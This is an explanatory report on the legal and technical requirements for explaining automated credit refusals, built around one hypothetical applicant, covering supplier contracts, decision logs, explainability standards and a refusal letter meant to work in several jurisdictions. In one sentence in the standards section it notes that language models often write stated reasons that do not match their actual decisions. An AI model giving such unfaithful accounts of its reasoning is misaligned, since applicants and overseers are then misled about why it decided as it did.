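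A waiver would help the lender only with its supervisor. Regulation B would still require accurate reasons for refusing Ana, and under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* a model's complexity does not excuse a failure to explain its decisions. The lender could satisfy every condition on the list and still be unable to write her a lawful letter. For credit decisions, it should therefore check that it can write the letter before it asks anyone to accept an opaque model.

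### When the developer holds the evidence

The lender owes Ana the explanation, but the software company has the training data, test results and old versions of the formula. Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that several companies may each control part of a decision, including cloud providers and the makers of underlying models. Half the firms in a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA had only a partial understanding of their AI because they used other companies' models.

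Supervisors differ on what a firm should do about this. SR 11-7 let banks rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs and watching the output) and on comparison with other models. Japan accepts validation based on the best available information. The United Arab Emirates is the strictest, and treats a bought-in model as unfit for use if the firm does not fully understand it. Singapore holds firms accountable for AI in their services even when someone else developed or operates it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

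Sensitivity analysis would work very well on Ana's formula, because the lender could score her once, change each of the four inputs in turn, and work out the whole formula from the five results. The lender still would not know which past loans the developer had used or why a year at an address is worth 5 points. Five results would reveal almost nothing about a neural network.

The AI Act covers only part of the gap, since the lender gets the instructions for use and the authorities get the full documentation. Colorado's duties on developers will help there, but elsewhere the lender largely depends on its contract, which should require the developer to:

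- identify the version behind every score, and announce changes before they take effect
- keep each retired version in working order for as long as customers can bring claims, or give the lender a copy
- supply the reasons for an individual score, with the method and reference group it used
- disclose the training data's source and period, the test results and the known limits
- answer questions about a disputed decision within, say, ten working days, because the lender may have only a month to reply
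- let the lender's auditors examine the system, and let the lender pass trade secrets to an authority or court that asks for them
- obtain the same commitments from its own suppliers, and hand over the records if it closes down

A large supplier may refuse most of this to a small lender. The lender can then buy a different product, or use this one only for tasks that do not decide anyone's application. If it signs anyway, it will owe explanations it may be unable to give.

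### Reconstructing Ana's refusal a year later

Suppose the lender refused Ana on 12 May 2026 and she complains in May 2027. In the meantime the developer has cut the deduction for a missed payment from 40 points to 30, and the lender has lowered its cutoff from 480 to 470. The lender can reconstruct the refusal only if it saved the details when it made the decision. Each missing item causes a different problem:

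| Item in the log | Ana's entry | What happens if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The version in use on 12 May 2026, with its weights | The lender runs the new version, gets 420, and appears to have given her the wrong score |
| Inputs | Income 2,000, debt ratio 35%, two missed payments, one year at address | The lender uses her current details. The extra year at her address alone gives 405 under the old formula |
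| Score | 400 | The lender can recalculate a score but has nothing to check it against |
| Threshold | 480 | The lender compares 400 with 470, so the 80-point shortfall looks like a mistake |
| Reference group | Applicants just above the pass mark, with averages of 3,250, 40%, one missed payment and three years | A reviewer compares her with all applicants, finds that income mattered least, and concludes that the letter was false |
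| Reviewer's notes | No employee considered the application | Nobody can establish whether a person made or could have changed the decision |

The lender should save the source of each input as well as its value. If the credit register later removes one of Ana's missed payments, a fresh extract will give her a score of 440, and without the saved source the lender will have no proof of what it saw in 2026. The lender should also save the reference group's averages, not just its name, because the averages change as new applicants arrive. If it estimated the attributions from a random sample, it should save that sample too.

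If an employee reviewed the application, the notes should record what he read, when he saw the score, whether he could overrule it, and why he agreed or disagreed with it. A ticked box marked "reviewed" proves very little, and Uber lost its case in Amsterdam because it had no better proof.

Many ordinary logs would fail this test. Piernot observes that companies often record an AI service's inputs and outputs but omit the model version, configuration, thresholds and any later processing. Logs for a language model may also omit the prompt and the documents it retrieved. Suppliers also update hosted models, so a system that a lender tested in spring may behave differently by autumn.

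The lender also has to keep the log long enough. The AI Act generally requires automatically generated logs to be kept for at least six months. That would be too short for Ana, but financial firms must keep these logs with their other regulatory records. Regulation B requires lenders to keep a consumer's application and the reasons for refusing it for 25 months. The GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary, so the lender should set a period based on how long customers have to bring claims, and restrict who can open old files.

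A lender can find gaps in its log before a customer does. Every few months, it could pick ten old refusals and ask someone who had no part in them to reproduce the score, the decision and the order of the reasons from the log alone. The log is incomplete if that person has to ask the developer for help.

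## Using technical standards and industry schemes

Ana's lender has had to set many rules for itself, such as which reference group to use and how often the reasons may change between runs. Some published standards help with vocabulary, planning and paperwork. But none of the main documents on explainability sets a minimum accuracy for a refusal letter, and several contain only advice.

### ISO/IEC TS 6254

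The most relevant document is TS 6254, a technical specification from the worldwide standards organisations ISO and IEC. Their joint committee on AI wrote it, with experts sent by national standards bodies. The project began in February 2021 and had a draft by June 2023, according to AI Standards Hub's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Objectives and approaches for explainability of ML models*. ISO and IEC published the final text in September 2025.

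ISO/IEC TS 6254, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025), describes methods and provides "guidance concerning the applicability" of each. Its introduction offers a "non-exhaustive" list of approaches that organisations can use to comply with regulation. A lender can consult this list, but it contains no test to pass or fail. In Denmark the specification has the status of "DS-information" (Danish Standards, *Information technology*, 2025).

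National bodies have sometimes promoted TS 6254 more boldly. BSI's *Global guidance set to drive trust and transparency in AI decision-making* (2025), a press release from the UK's standards body, claims that the specification "improves the clarity of credit decisions", but offers no evidence. One of the press release's two examples of explainable AI is IBM's AI Fairness 360, a toolkit for measuring bias, although TS 6254 excludes fairness frameworks from its scope.

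The specification covers ten groups of stakeholders, including developers, auditors, authorities and "AI subjects" such as Ana. The entries on AI subjects and six other groups fit on one page, while the catalogue of methods runs to about 25 pages. The specification is therefore probably more useful to the lender's data scientists than to whoever writes the letter.

It also follows a system through eight stages of its life. A lender could use the stages as a timetable, with tasks like these:

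| Stage | Example for Ana's lender |
|---|---|
| Inception | List who will need explanations and which laws apply |
| Design and development | Choose a readable formula or a post-hoc method |
| Verification and validation | Test whether the stated reasons are true of the model |
| Deployment | Train loan officers to read the explanations |
| Operation and monitoring | Sort complaints about refusal letters |
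| Continuous validation | If the model keeps learning, check whether the reasons drift |
| Re-evaluation | Ask whether the method still suits the model and the law |
| Retirement | Keep the old version for later disputes |

The catalogue divides the methods into four families. The first is post-hoc methods, which can be local or global. The second is models that people can read, and the third is empirical analysis, such as studying a model's errors or removing parts of it. The fourth is systems designed to produce explanatory material as they work, including rationales generated as an extra output. Deployers have reason to be wary of these rationales, because language models often write reasons that do not match their decisions.

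### Definitions that can mislead a lender

In the draft that ISO/IEC circulated in March 2025, a "closed box" is a system from which outsiders can obtain only the outputs, and an "opaque box" is one that people cannot understand from its structure. If a supplier kept Ana's formula secret, it would be closed but not opaque, while the reverse is true of a large neural network whose parameters anyone can download. The lender could get access to the formula with a better contract, but no contract would make the network understandable.

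The draft uses "decision" more narrowly than the law does, to mean whatever the AI system produces to fulfil its task. If the task is to calculate a score, the decision is the score of 400, and a loan officer's refusal falls outside the definition. A lender that explained only this "decision" would omit the cutoff of 480.

The biggest pitfall is the definition of an explanation, which allows either a "rationale" or a "justification". A rationale identifies causes that affected the system's decision, while a justification only has to give sufficient grounds for choosing that decision, "without assumption" about what affected it.

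Suppose the lender told Ana that two missed payments are enough for a refusal under its general lending policy, but the software had used only the formula. The statement would be a justification, and therefore an explanation under the draft's definition. It would not satisfy *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* or Regulation B, because it does not describe how the lender reached its decision. A lender that uses ISO's vocabulary in its internal rules should specify that customers must receive the rationale.

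The draft also defines "behavioural accuracy", which is roughly how well the system's real decisions match what an explanation leads people to expect. This is worth measuring, but it does not establish that the stated reasons are right. Rudin objected to post-hoc explanations on the grounds that a second model can reach the same results from different inputs.

### Transparency standards from ISO/IEC and IEEE

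ISO/IEC 12792, also from 2025, is a full international standard, so it has a higher formal status than TS 6254. iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025) describes it as a structured taxonomy of information that helps people identify and meet transparency needs. A lender could use it as a list of headings when asking a developer for documents. An auditor could check whether the developer had covered the headings, but that would not show whether the information was correct or whether Ana could understand it.

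The document became a European standard in November 2025, but adoption alone does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The standard must also be cited in the Official Journal.

IEEE, a professional association of engineers, completed its standard 7001 in 2021. The standard sets out "measurable, testable levels of transparency", from 0 to 5, for several audiences, including users, the general public, certifiers and accident investigators. In the scheme that the working group published in 2021, a system reached level 1 for users if they had accessible information on how it worked. At level 3 they could ask why it had just done something, and at level 4 they could ask what it would do in a given situation.

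Level 4 resembles the "what if" questions that Huang and Grote want applicants to be able to ask. A tester can confirm that a system answers such questions more easily than they can confirm that the answers are true. Ana also doesn't fit neatly into the standard's audiences, because the loan officer, not Ana, uses the system.

IEEE has two other projects on explainable AI. IEEE 2894, published in 2024, is a guide to the architecture of explainable systems. IEEE uses the term "guide" for documents that suggest options without imposing requirements. The second project, P2976, was more ambitious and was meant to define the conditions an AI system must meet to be called explainable, including a category for partially explainable systems.

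### NIST, DIN and ETSI

In September 2021 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles of explainable AI. A system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, and its audience should be able to understand the explanation. The explanation should correctly reflect how the system reached the output. The system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident in its output.

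A clear but false letter would satisfy the first two principles and fail the third. The fourth goes beyond most laws on explanation. Under it, a system built without data on people like the applicant should decline to score her, or at least warn the loan officer.

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, lists "explainable and interpretable" as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Organisations that use it should explain, validate and document a model and interpret its output in context, but they decide how much explanation is enough. NIST did not turn its 2021 principles into a certification scheme, and a lender that cites them as NIST's latest position is out of date because the framework is newer.

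Germany's DIN SPEC 92001-3 (2023) deals with explainability over an AI system's life cycle. It covers the sources of opacity, the problems opacity causes for different people and the explanations that might reduce them. A temporary group of interested organisations can write a DIN SPEC faster than a committee can write a full German standard, because the process does not require the same broad consensus.

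ETSI, a European standards organisation, published TS 104 224 in 2025 as part of its work on securing AI. The specification therefore treats explanation partly as a way to investigate faults and attacks. It separates static information, such as a system's purpose and the sources of its data, from evidence about what the system does while running. For Ana's lender, the developer could write the static information once, but the evidence about how the system handled her application would have to come from its log.

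| Document | What it asks of its user | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Match methods to audiences and life-cycle stages | Nothing formal |
| ISO/IEC 12792 | Organise information about a system under common headings | Whether the headings are covered |
| IEEE 7001 | Reach a chosen level of transparency for each audience | The level reached |
| IEEE 2894 | Consider a suggested architecture | Nothing formal |
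| NIST's four principles | Give understandable and accurate reasons, and respect the system's limits | Nothing formal |
| DIN SPEC 92001-3 | Identify opacity and plan explanations | Whether a plan exists |
| ETSI TS 104 224 | Document the system and keep evidence of its operation | Whether the records exist |

### The European standards for the AI Act

Harmonised standards could have much more legal weight. The European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act. Its *General FAQ* lists ten areas for these standards, including human oversight and "transparency and information provisions for users". Each cited standard will have an annex that links its clauses to the law.

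According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft on transparency, prEN 18229-2, contains requirements as well as guidance and is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The committee has reorganised this work more than once. Logging, transparency and human oversight originally shared one draft. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a listing from Serbia's standards body, shows that transparency and human oversight still shared a draft in March 2026.

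They have since become separate documents. The human oversight draft was open for public comment in Germany until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The transparency document is also a draft, as the "pr" in its name shows. After public comment, the committee still has to address the objections and finish the text, and the Commission has to assess it, so a citation seems unlikely until well into 2027.

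The harmonised standard on quality management, EN 18286, is further ahead. It gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a clearer route to compliance with Article 17 in particular. The standard might help a developer organise its work on explanations, but the presumption of conformity does not cover the explanations themselves.

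Companies cannot simply rely on an international certificate to meet Article 17 of the AI Act. Many have adopted ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI against which auditors can certify an organisation. The European Commission considered the standard for this purpose but rejected it because its concept of risk and overall objective differ from the Act's.

A finished transparency standard probably would not settle what Ana's lender must write. The Commission's request covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43, which deal with high-risk systems and their certification, but not Article 86. A developer could use the standard to show that its system gives the lender enough information, but the lender would gain no presumption that its letter is adequate under Article 86, the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive.

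The standard might still provide testable requirements, which the laws lack. The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards calls for clear wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and for tests that others can reproduce. "The explanation must be meaningful" would fail that checklist, while "The screen must show the four largest attributions and name the reference group" would be more likely to pass, because two testers could reach the same verdict.

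### How late standards helped to delay the law

CEN and CENELEC set up their AI committee in June 2021. The Commission made its first request for standards in 2023, before the AI Act became law, and had to amend it in 2025 to match the final text. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and found problems with their level of technical detail, structure, scope and how they fitted together.

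Work on the standards then accelerated significantly between December 2025 and February 2026, according to *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation. By that time the Commission had already proposed postponing the high-risk rules. The law firm Cooley says the late standards are the main reason for the 16-month delay to the rules for systems such as credit scoring, because companies would otherwise have had to demonstrate compliance without finished benchmarks.

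The missing standards did not make a delay inevitable. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so companies could have complied without them, though with less certainty and probably at greater cost. The Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" of its own. The Commission told an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had no plan to do so but might fill the gaps with guidance.

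The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to cut the average time for standard-setting in general from six years to four, with clearer deadlines and a larger role for outside specifications. This might eventually allow documents from bodies such as IEEE to be used for EU compliance.

### Reason codes, cards and Singapore's toolkit

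Some industry schemes are far more widely used than the formal standards. In the United States, credit scores come with reason codes, short numbers that stand for phrases such as "serious delinquency" or "balances too high compared with credit limits". The codes help lenders disclose the key factors behind a score, as federal law requires. VantageScore, a company that develops credit scores, runs a free website that translates its codes into plain language.

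Reason codes are familiar and easy to use, but they cover only the agency's score. A typical American credit score does not use income, so its codes could mention Ana's missed payments but not her income. Her income was the main reason for her refusal, so a letter that only copied the codes would be wrong.

Model cards describe a whole model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the cards in 2019 to record a model's intended use, its training and evaluation data, its performance for different groups and its limitations. System cards extend the idea to a complete product. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long ones with their language models, mainly about capabilities and safety tests. If Ana's lender used such a model, the card might list known weaknesses but would contain nothing about her file.

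Singapore's Veritas project is closer to a lender's needs. It builds on the principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency that the central bank, MAS, published for financial firms in 2018. MAS convened a group of banks, insurers and technology companies, which turned the principles into assessment questions and free software. The group's first case studies included credit scoring, and the second version of the software, from 2023, can calculate SHAP values for individual customers.

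Seven financial institutions tried fitting the Veritas method into their existing controls and published what they learned. This is better evidence of use than exists for most schemes, although it comes from volunteers. Firms assess themselves, so a completed assessment shows that somebody at the firm considered the questions, but not that an independent tester agreed with the answers.

### How completely organisations fill in the forms

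A template helps only if people complete it. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues published an analysis of 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. About three-quarters had some information in the training section, but fewer than a fifth had completed the section on limitations, and fewer than a fifth the one on evaluation. A lender would most need those last two sections before using a model to assess loan applications. Many of the models were hobby or research projects, so a commercial supplier of credit scores might do better.

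Large companies also leave gaps in what they disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores major AI developers out of 100 on their disclosures. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers made the questions harder.

Compulsory forms have had problems too. The UK government has a standard template for public bodies to describe their algorithmic tools, and made it mandatory for central departments in 2024. The template asks for useful information, including how a tool affects decisions, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that only 33 records had been published by January 2025.

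A lender buying a model should therefore ask the seller to fill in any blank section of the card, and decide whether to buy based on the answer. It should also check a few entries against the model itself, because a complete card can still be wrong, and all these studies measured only whether information was present.

### One word, several meanings

Even the central terms vary between documents:

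| Document | Explainability | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Lets an audience "comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour" | An interpretation is the "result of understanding (by a human)" |
| ISO/IEC 22989, the general AI vocabulary (2022) | Ability to "express important factors influencing the AI system results" | No separate role in this definition |
| NIST's 2023 framework | "A representation of the mechanisms" behind a system's operation | "The meaning of AI systems' output" in the context of its purpose |
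| IEEE 7001 working group (2021) | How far the decision process is "accessible to non-expert stakeholders" | Treated as part of transparency |

ETSI prefers "explicability", by which it means that someone can account for or understand an action.

These differences would affect what Ana receives. A list naming income and missed payments expresses important factors, so it could meet the 2022 ISO definition. It would meet the TS 6254 definition only if she could understand the reasons from it. Under NIST's definitions, the formula concerns explainability, while telling her that one in eight people with a score of 400 defaults concerns interpretability. Computer scientists usually mean neither of these when they call a model interpretable.

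In the introduction to TS 6254, ISO acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and adopts "explainability" as an umbrella term. But TS 6254 introduces a definition that differs from the one ISO and IEC had published three years earlier. A contract that merely promises an "explainable" system is therefore of almost no use. The lender should name the document it means or, better still, describe the output it needs, such as the four largest attributions for each refused applicant.

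### Who writes the standards, and who can read them

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the writing of AI standards. It wanted the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the meeting minutes made public.

The Commission replied that, according to a survey of the European committee, more than half of the experts were from civil society, public authorities or academia, or were independent. It also considered industry's participation reasonable, since the work needs technical expertise and companies are the main users of the results. Consumer, trade union, environmental and small-business organisations take part with EU funding, but they struggle with the cost and length of the process.

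The survey does not really answer the complaint. It relied on participants' descriptions of themselves, and an "independent" consultant may have industrial clients. Even the Commission could see only which national body had appointed each expert. The committee's code of conduct forbids participants to reveal, without consent, who said what or whom the speaker worked for. This confidentiality may encourage frank discussion, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the membership is balanced.

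On 25 November 2026 the European Ombudsman closed the case without finding maladministration. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies to make their procedures more open.

Price is another obstacle. The German edition of ISO/IEC 12792 has 61 pages and costs at least €155.30, according to DIN Media's *Information technology* (2026). A bank can easily afford that, but it is a lot for an applicant who wants to check one sentence in a privacy policy. NIST, ETSI and DIN offer their explainability documents for free, and IEEE has made 7001 free to read, so charging readers is a choice about how to fund the work.

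In a case brought by the campaign groups Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in March 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission accepts this for standards cited in the Official Journal but not for drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. On that view, a consumer group has a right to see EN 18286 but no right to see the transparency draft while the committee can still change it. The ruling does not give the public a right to see TS 6254 either. If Ana's lender told her that its explanations followed the specification, she would have to buy a copy to find out that this commits the lender to almost nothing.

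## Writing one explanation for several legal regimes

Suppose Ana's lender has customers in Vienna, Denver and London and wants to send them all the same refusal letter. The letter must satisfy EU law, US federal credit law, Colorado's act and UK data protection law. The UK is a useful addition because companies there must give an explanation even if no one asks for one. The refusal happens in January 2027, when Colorado's act applies, and software makes the decision without human involvement.

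This case favours a single letter because the formula has only four inputs and the lender knows exactly how it produced the score.

### Building the letter

The opening is easy:

> We have refused your application for a personal loan.

All four regimes require the lender to tell Ana this without waiting for a request. It then describes the system's role:

> Our software gave your application 400 points. It refuses every application below 480, and no employee considered yours.

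EU consumer credit law requires the lender to disclose the automated processing when it refuses the applicant. The UK regulator's draft guidance requires an account of how the lender reached the decision. US federal credit law requires neither. Colorado's statute lets a lender describe the system's role in "a brief statement" in its federal notice, so the two sentences above give more detail than Colorado requires.

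Next come the data:

> We used your monthly income of 2,000, your debt ratio of 35%, your one year at your address, and two missed payments, due on 3 March and 3 April 2026. The missed payments come from a credit agency's records, which can contain mistakes. The agency did not make this decision and cannot explain it.

The lender would insert the agency's name, which American law requires along with the last sentence. EU law requires the lender to identify the credit database it relied on. The warning about mistakes is an attempt to cover the "risks" of automated processing, a term the Consumer Credit Directive uses but does not define. In Colorado, Ana would have to ask for the categories and sources of the data.

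> Compared with applicants who narrowly passed, you lost 50 points because of your income, 40 because of your missed payments and 10 because of your short time at your address. The attached table shows how we calculated your score.

American law requires the lender to disclose the reasons but not the points. The table is mainly for Vienna, where Ana can demand to know the procedure the lender actually applied.

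> If your debt repayments had stayed the same, an income of about 3,080 would have been enough. Our rules may change before you apply again.

None of the four regimes clearly requires this advice. The Court of Justice accepted that similar information might be a sufficient explanation in a case like CK's, but did not require it.

> If any of these figures is wrong, you can send us evidence and we will score your application again. You can also ask an employee to review the decision. The reviewer will consider anything you send and can approve the loan.

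In Colorado, the lender must explain the rights to correction and human review in its notice. Federal credit law lets Ana dispute her credit report but gives her no right to human review. A lender that sends this paragraph to customers in every American state therefore has to provide reviews that most of them could not otherwise demand.

The invitation to send further evidence could matter more than the advice about income. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people in the EU already have some legal rights to the kinds of evidence that should overturn a decision, including evidence the lender overlooked.

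### The letter against the four regimes

In the grid, "automatic" means the lender must provide the information without being asked, and "draft" marks content that appears only in the UK regulator's draft guidance. The EU column combines the GDPR with the Consumer Credit Directive. The Colorado column covers the act but not the attorney general's draft rules.

| Content | EU | US federal credit law | Colorado | UK |
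|---|---|---|---|---|
| The decision | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| The system's role | Use of automation automatic, details on request | Not required | Automatic | Automatic (draft) |
| Data used | Credit database automatic, the rest on request | Name of credit agency automatic | Categories and sources on request | Recommended in part (draft) |
| Main reasons | On request | Automatic, or on request if the notice offers them | Not required | Automatic (draft) |
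| How the score was calculated | On request | Not required | Not required | Outline automatic (draft) |
| What would have changed the result | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| How to correct data | On request | Automatic for credit reports | Automatic | On request |
| How to get human review | Automatic | Not required | Automatic | Automatic in effect |

Only the decision itself is automatic in all four columns. The lender can still cover the other rows by giving every customer the fullest version any regime requires. Most of the extra sentences are legally harmless where they are optional.

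Completing the grid does not guarantee a useful letter. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which compares explanation rights in several legal systems, repeats Edwards and Veale's warning that even correct figures are of little use to people who cannot act on them, for example by disputing the decision or fixing an error.

### Where one letter fails

Some sentences in an explanation apply in only one country. An American refusal notice must mention the federal ban on credit discrimination and give the address of the agency that enforces it, but that agency cannot help a customer in Vienna. An American customer also needs to know that she has 60 days to request a free credit report. A customer in Austria can request her data free of charge without that deadline, so the same sentence might make her think she is too late.

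The deadlines are easier to reconcile. A letter sent on the day the lender refuses her meets all of them. But the letter cannot replace a notice due earlier. Colorado requires a notice before the lender uses the system, and the GDPR requires information when the lender collects the data. California's notice, where it applies, must be more detailed. According to Zweifel-Keegan, it must cover the human's role, whether the output is the only factor, and how the business would decide if the person opted out. The letter would arrive too late for a customer to use that information.

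The letter also cannot replace later answers. If Ana asks in June what data the lender holds about her, the lender has a month to reply under the GDPR, regardless of what it told her in January. If an employee has reviewed her case by then, the January letter no longer describes the whole decision.

A single template also fails when the lender changes how it decides. Suppose a loan officer seriously considers Ana's score together with her bank statements, or assesses her application without any software. The duty to explain would change as follows:

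| Law | Software decides alone | Officer seriously considers the score | Officer uses no software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, automated decisions | Yes | No | No |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Yes | Yes | No |
| US federal credit law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Colorado | Yes | Yes, if the score affected the outcome | No |
| UK | Yes | No | No |

In the middle case, the sentence "no employee considered yours" would be false everywhere. A London lender could choose to explain the decision anyway, but it should not tell Ana that the rules on solely automated decisions entitle her to a review when they don't.

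Colorado's act can also apply when the lender grants the loan. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a legal blog, the adverse outcomes that require a notice include significantly worse pricing. If Ana accepted a loan at a higher rate than she had applied for, Regulation B would not require a refusal notice, but Colorado might still require an explanation. That explanation would need a different opening sentence and reasons for the price.

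Trade secrets are a harder problem. The attached table gives Ana 80 points for an income of 2,000, so she can work out that each unit of income is worth 0.04 points. She can work out the other weights the same way, and the table also gives the starting value of 500, so one letter reveals the entire formula. Colorado would let the lender withhold the weights as a trade secret if it told her it was doing so. In the EU, the lender would have to submit the disputed information to an authority or a court. A lender that sends the table to every rejected customer in Vienna would struggle to argue in Denver that the weights are secret.

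The regimes also differ on whether the reasons must come from the model or from the whole decision. Another applicant passes with a score of 485, but a loan officer refuses him because his job ends next month, a fact the formula does not use. An explanation of the formula would show him only why he passed. Regulation B requires the lender to include the officer's reason, and the Consumer Credit Directive requires the lender to explain how the score affected the decision.

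*Déjà vu?*, an article on explanations under the GDPR and the AI Act, finds a similar difference between the GDPR's "logic involved" and the "main elements of the decision" in Article 86 of the AI Act. It concludes that Article 86 complements the GDPR's protection, although the two appear similar. The lender therefore cannot always use an explanation of the score to explain the refusal.

### Three main reasons for one refusal

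Regulation B's commentary allows a lender to compare Ana with all applicants or with those who narrowly passed. Two American lenders with the same formula could therefore send her different letters. In Vienna, a lender could also list the points in the order of the largest deductions, because the formula itself does not compare her with anybody. All three letters would be accurate:

| Letter | Main reason | Next reason | What Ana might do first |
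|---|---|---|---|
| Compares her with all applicants | Missed payments | Debt ratio | Check her credit record |
| Compares her with narrow passes | Income | Missed payments | Look for better-paid work |
| Lists the raw deductions | Debt ratio | Missed payments | Repay some of her debts |

The combined letter has this conflict because its first page attributes the decision to Ana's income and omits her debts, while the attached table shows that her debts took 105 points off her score, more than anything else. She could reasonably suspect that the lender had hidden the real reason. One more sentence would help: "Your debts took 105 points off your score, but the average applicant who narrowly passed lost 120 for theirs."

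That sentence resolves the contradiction within one lender's letter, but it doesn't help an applicant when two lenders refuse her and cite different main weaknesses. She may conclude that the lenders use different formulas when only their comparisons differ.

### Comparing legal requirements with technical ones

Researchers have tried to work out which technical properties an explanation needs to satisfy the law. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, examined European and partly German law from the perspective of four groups:

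- company directors who rely on a model's recommendation and may have to defend that choice
- people affected by a decision, such as loan applicants
- developers, who have to make a safe product
- operators, who may be liable for the harm it causes

Directors and affected people need explanations of individual decisions, while developers and operators need explanations of the whole model. For each group, the researchers described a task and derived requirements from it. They used the twelve properties in Nauta's review and added five about the process, such as whether people can object to an explanation and whether the company can save it for later examination.

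They concluded that each field of law requires different properties and that existing methods do not fully satisfy any of them. The methods were weakest on correctness and estimates of confidence. A director deciding whether to trust a score might need to know that the explanation is uncertain. Ana's formula has no such uncertainty, but a neural network's attributions might depend on a random sample, and none of the rows in the grid would show this.

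The analysis relies on legal reasoning and did not test methods on real decisions. It predates *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, so it treats the GDPR's right to an explanation as unsettled. The researchers deliberately set no requirements for testing explanations because different tests can contradict each other. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber returned to the subject in a 2026 systematic review, which Günther and colleagues cite among work on the combined implications of the GDPR and the AI Act.

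Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé (2025), in *How should an explanation be?*, took a different approach. They drew up a list of technical criteria from three widely read publications, expanded it from related papers, and kept the five that all the papers had in common:

| Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Complexity | How easily the user can understand the explanation |
| Fidelity | How closely the explanation matches the model |
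| Accuracy | How well the explanation predicts the true outcome for new cases |
| Robustness | Whether similar cases get similar explanations |
| Homogeneity | Whether fidelity is equal across groups of people |

They then mapped these onto five legal criteria, drawn from European requirements to explain and justify decisions, and linked them to duties in the AI Act where they could.

Homogeneity is the most useful addition to the tests that Ana's lender already runs. Suppose its explanation tool names the correct main reason in 95 of 100 refusals of older applicants but only 80 of 100 refusals of younger ones. With equal numbers of refusals in each group, the tool is right 87.5% of the time overall, which could hide that younger applicants receive four times as many letters giving the wrong main reason. The lender would have to compare results by group to discover this, because a single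 letter, however complete, couldn't show it.

Fidelity and accuracy can also conflict. If the lender's model wrongly predicts that Ana will default, a faithful explanation must reproduce that mistake. A refusal letter should put fidelity first, because Ana needs to know the lender's actual reason for refusing her.

Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues describe compliance as a circular process that a company has to repeat, and they expect people to adapt the mapping's criteria to each case. A loan applicant and a data scientist looking for a fault need very different explanations of the same model. The mapping covers only European law, so a lender cannot use it to tell whether a good explanation in Vienna would satisfy Regulation B.

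### One right or several?

Some objections to a common right concern the kind of decision. Cordasco and Véliz consider decisions in which people have to discover the right criteria as they go, instead of stating them in advance. They argue that reliable, easily verified explanations can conflict with making these decisions accurately. A company that had to give a demanding, "thick" explanation every time would make worse decisions. People's interest in speaking up for themselves therefore cannot support a general right to such explanations, although legality, fairness or trust can still justify one in particular cases.

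The argument has little force against Ana's claim. Her lender chose its criteria before she applied, and explaining them would not make the formula less accurate. The argument is stronger when an employer is choosing a research director, because the employer might recognise in a candidate an unusual strength that no one had thought to list. Even then, a candidate who suspects discrimination has a claim based on fairness.

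Dirutigliano and Baldini support a right to an explanation but think how it applies should depend on the context. In *The Right to Explanation* (2025), they argue that Article 86 is innovative but has structural weaknesses, particularly in enforcement and accountability. *An Uninterpretable Right* is more sceptical and calls such rights "reassuring but ultimately misleading", because legal and machine reasoning do not match. That criticism applies mainly to complex models. Ana's lender can trace every point in her score but still has to justify the rule behind the score.

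In *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, Loredan (2026) looks for a basis for this approach in Article 25 of the GDPR, which requires controllers to build data protection into their systems. Such a basis would encourage lenders to plan the explanation while designing the model. A lender that did so could store the facts, points, comparison group and reviewer's reasons separately, then assemble a different letter for each country from the same record. Retention rules would still differ. Colorado requires lenders to keep records for three years, nearly a year longer than Regulation B does, while in the EU the lender would need a reason to keep personal data for that long.

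### Uniform rules or sector rules

The first argument for uniform rules is that they would cost less to follow. Ana's lender needs two letter templates in each of the EU, Colorado and the UK, one for decisions made by software alone and one for decisions that involve a loan officer. A uniform rule might reduce those six templates to two. Crenshaw complains that Colorado's interim draft differs unnecessarily from similar federal and state rules, and asks for rules that work with existing compliance systems.

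The possible saving is hard to estimate. Crenshaw also objects that Colorado has published no quantitative analysis of the cost of its rules. For a lender like Ana's, the extra cost may be modest, because the same calculations can support all six letters. It would be much higher for a company that had to buy a different explanation tool for each country.

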